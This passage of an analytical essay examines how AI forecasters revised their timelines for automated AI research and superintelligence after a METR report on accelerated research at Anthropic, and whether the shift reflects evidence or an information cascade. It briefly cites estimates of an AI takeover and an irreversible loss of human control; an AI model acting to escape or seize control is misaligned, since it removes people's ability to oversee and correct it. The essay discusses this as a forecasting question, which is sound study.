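Christiano's revision attracted the most attention. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview of 16 November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. But even before METR's report, on 10 September, he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction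 warning*.

Interests don't explain his position well. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, and he was calling on AI companies to pause progress in algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would hurt OpenAI considerably.

### Sooner does not mean more sudden

Christiano did more than anyone to make gradualism respectable, and his forecast doesn't establish that he had abandoned it. The forecast is about dates and risks, while his 2018 essay was about whether weaker AI would change the world first.

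His own test connects the two. By that test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and output grows by 3% that year, 10% the next, 25% in the third and 45% in the fourth. Output has then doubled in four years (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.45 ≈ 2.05) without doubling in any single year, so the takeoff is slow. If factories and robots multiply within months of superintelligence, there is no time for a four-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast. So someone who expects superintelligence next year is still a gradualist by this test only if they expect the physical economy to lag by several years.

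METR's finding describes gradual change. A year of progress at double the old pace leaves a company one year ahead of its old trend, while the jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare in other technologies were ten years or more. A gradualist could count the report as support, because AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence are already speeding up research, roughly as Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky's supporters could reply that AI has hardly affected the economy. The same measurements fit both views, which is one reason neither side has had to concede.

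Davidson most carefully separated AI automating AI research from the intelligence explosion that might follow. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he updated strongly towards full automation happening soon, but only moderately towards an explosion after that. An explosion requires a feedback loop that accelerates even if computing power stays fixed, and he examined each step of that loop. Better AI had increased the amount of research labour much more than he expected. The extra labour had sped up research without hitting a shortage of computing power, which ruled out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks but not a later bottleneck. More research effort had produced slightly more progress than he expected. He thought the outcome "could go either way", and was less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

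His post shows what a dated record can offer. He said which belief had changed, by roughly how much, and which evidence had changed it. He also changed his view only partway, and someone who was just following the mood in November would probably have gone further.

### The case for doubt

METR's central figure is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. If AI accounted for 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be about 1.3, which would have surprised the AI Futures Project much less than 1.7 did. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

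Critics of earlier Anthropic results had also suggested that the company might have trained an unusually large model, after which progress would slow again, or that it might have tuned its models to the benchmarks in its own index. METR's confidence about training compute is evidence against the first explanation but does little to rule out the second.

Others doubt that faster research at one company will lead to an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two agreed on more than their host had expected, including that even a 20% chance made a plan necessary.

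A reader who works with AI every day told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel (2026) answered such critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, having just published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. For a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that AI models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, and he still thought it naive to expect current models to automate all office work. A public doubter who moves this far risks some credibility, so his change of mind is better evidence than another enthusiast's would be. It is weaker evidence than it could be, though, because he was interviewing people who had already changed their minds, and they may have influenced him.

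### Strong evidence or a fragile consensus

Most of these revisions came a dozen days after METR's report. That speed alone is not evidence of copying, because everyone had read the same document and could have reacted to it separately, like people on Shalizi and Thomas's collapsing bridge. But the revisions were not independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own revision four days later.

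Cascades are fragile too, but if one had collapsed in November, we would expect minor news to have triggered it and views to have scattered as people went back to private evidence that pointed in different directions. Published views instead moved in one direction by different amounts. Davidson moved moderately on an explosion, and the AI Futures Project moved a long way on dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This pattern looks more like a group responding to one strong signal than a collapsed cascade. It isn't conclusive, since people who saw no reason to revise their views also had less reason to publish.

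Mowshowitz doubted that the signal was so strong. He thought many people were repairing an earlier failure to update, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their accelerating research for months, and he worried that some were now overreacting. The September warning and Christiano's early alarm support him on the first point. If most of the information was already public, a modest addition produced a large change in views, as would happen if the consensus were fragile. A simpler explanation is that METR's confirmation was new information even if Anthropic's claims were not. Companies have an interest in seeming to advance quickly, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so readers could reasonably discount its claims until an outside team had examined the data.

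Readers still had to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could not check the reasoning behind the 80%. Everyone who revised their views because of the report was therefore partly deferring to METR, and if METR misread the data, they share its error.

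People further from the source also deferred to one another. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to shorten his timelines because of recent events when he heard Christiano's interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he wrote that the interview added "further fuel", and that Christiano's standing gave his words considerable weight. Häggström's openness lets readers discount his view accordingly, but many others probably deferred without mentioning it.

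The November revision therefore seems to have been driven by evidence among the forecasters who changed their views most. They had published explicit models beforehand and could say which prediction had failed. There is little sign that they had copied their August views from others, so their change is hard to describe as the collapse of a cascade. A much larger audience learned of the report through these few people, and the record shows that this audience's opinion changed but not whose reasoning changed it.
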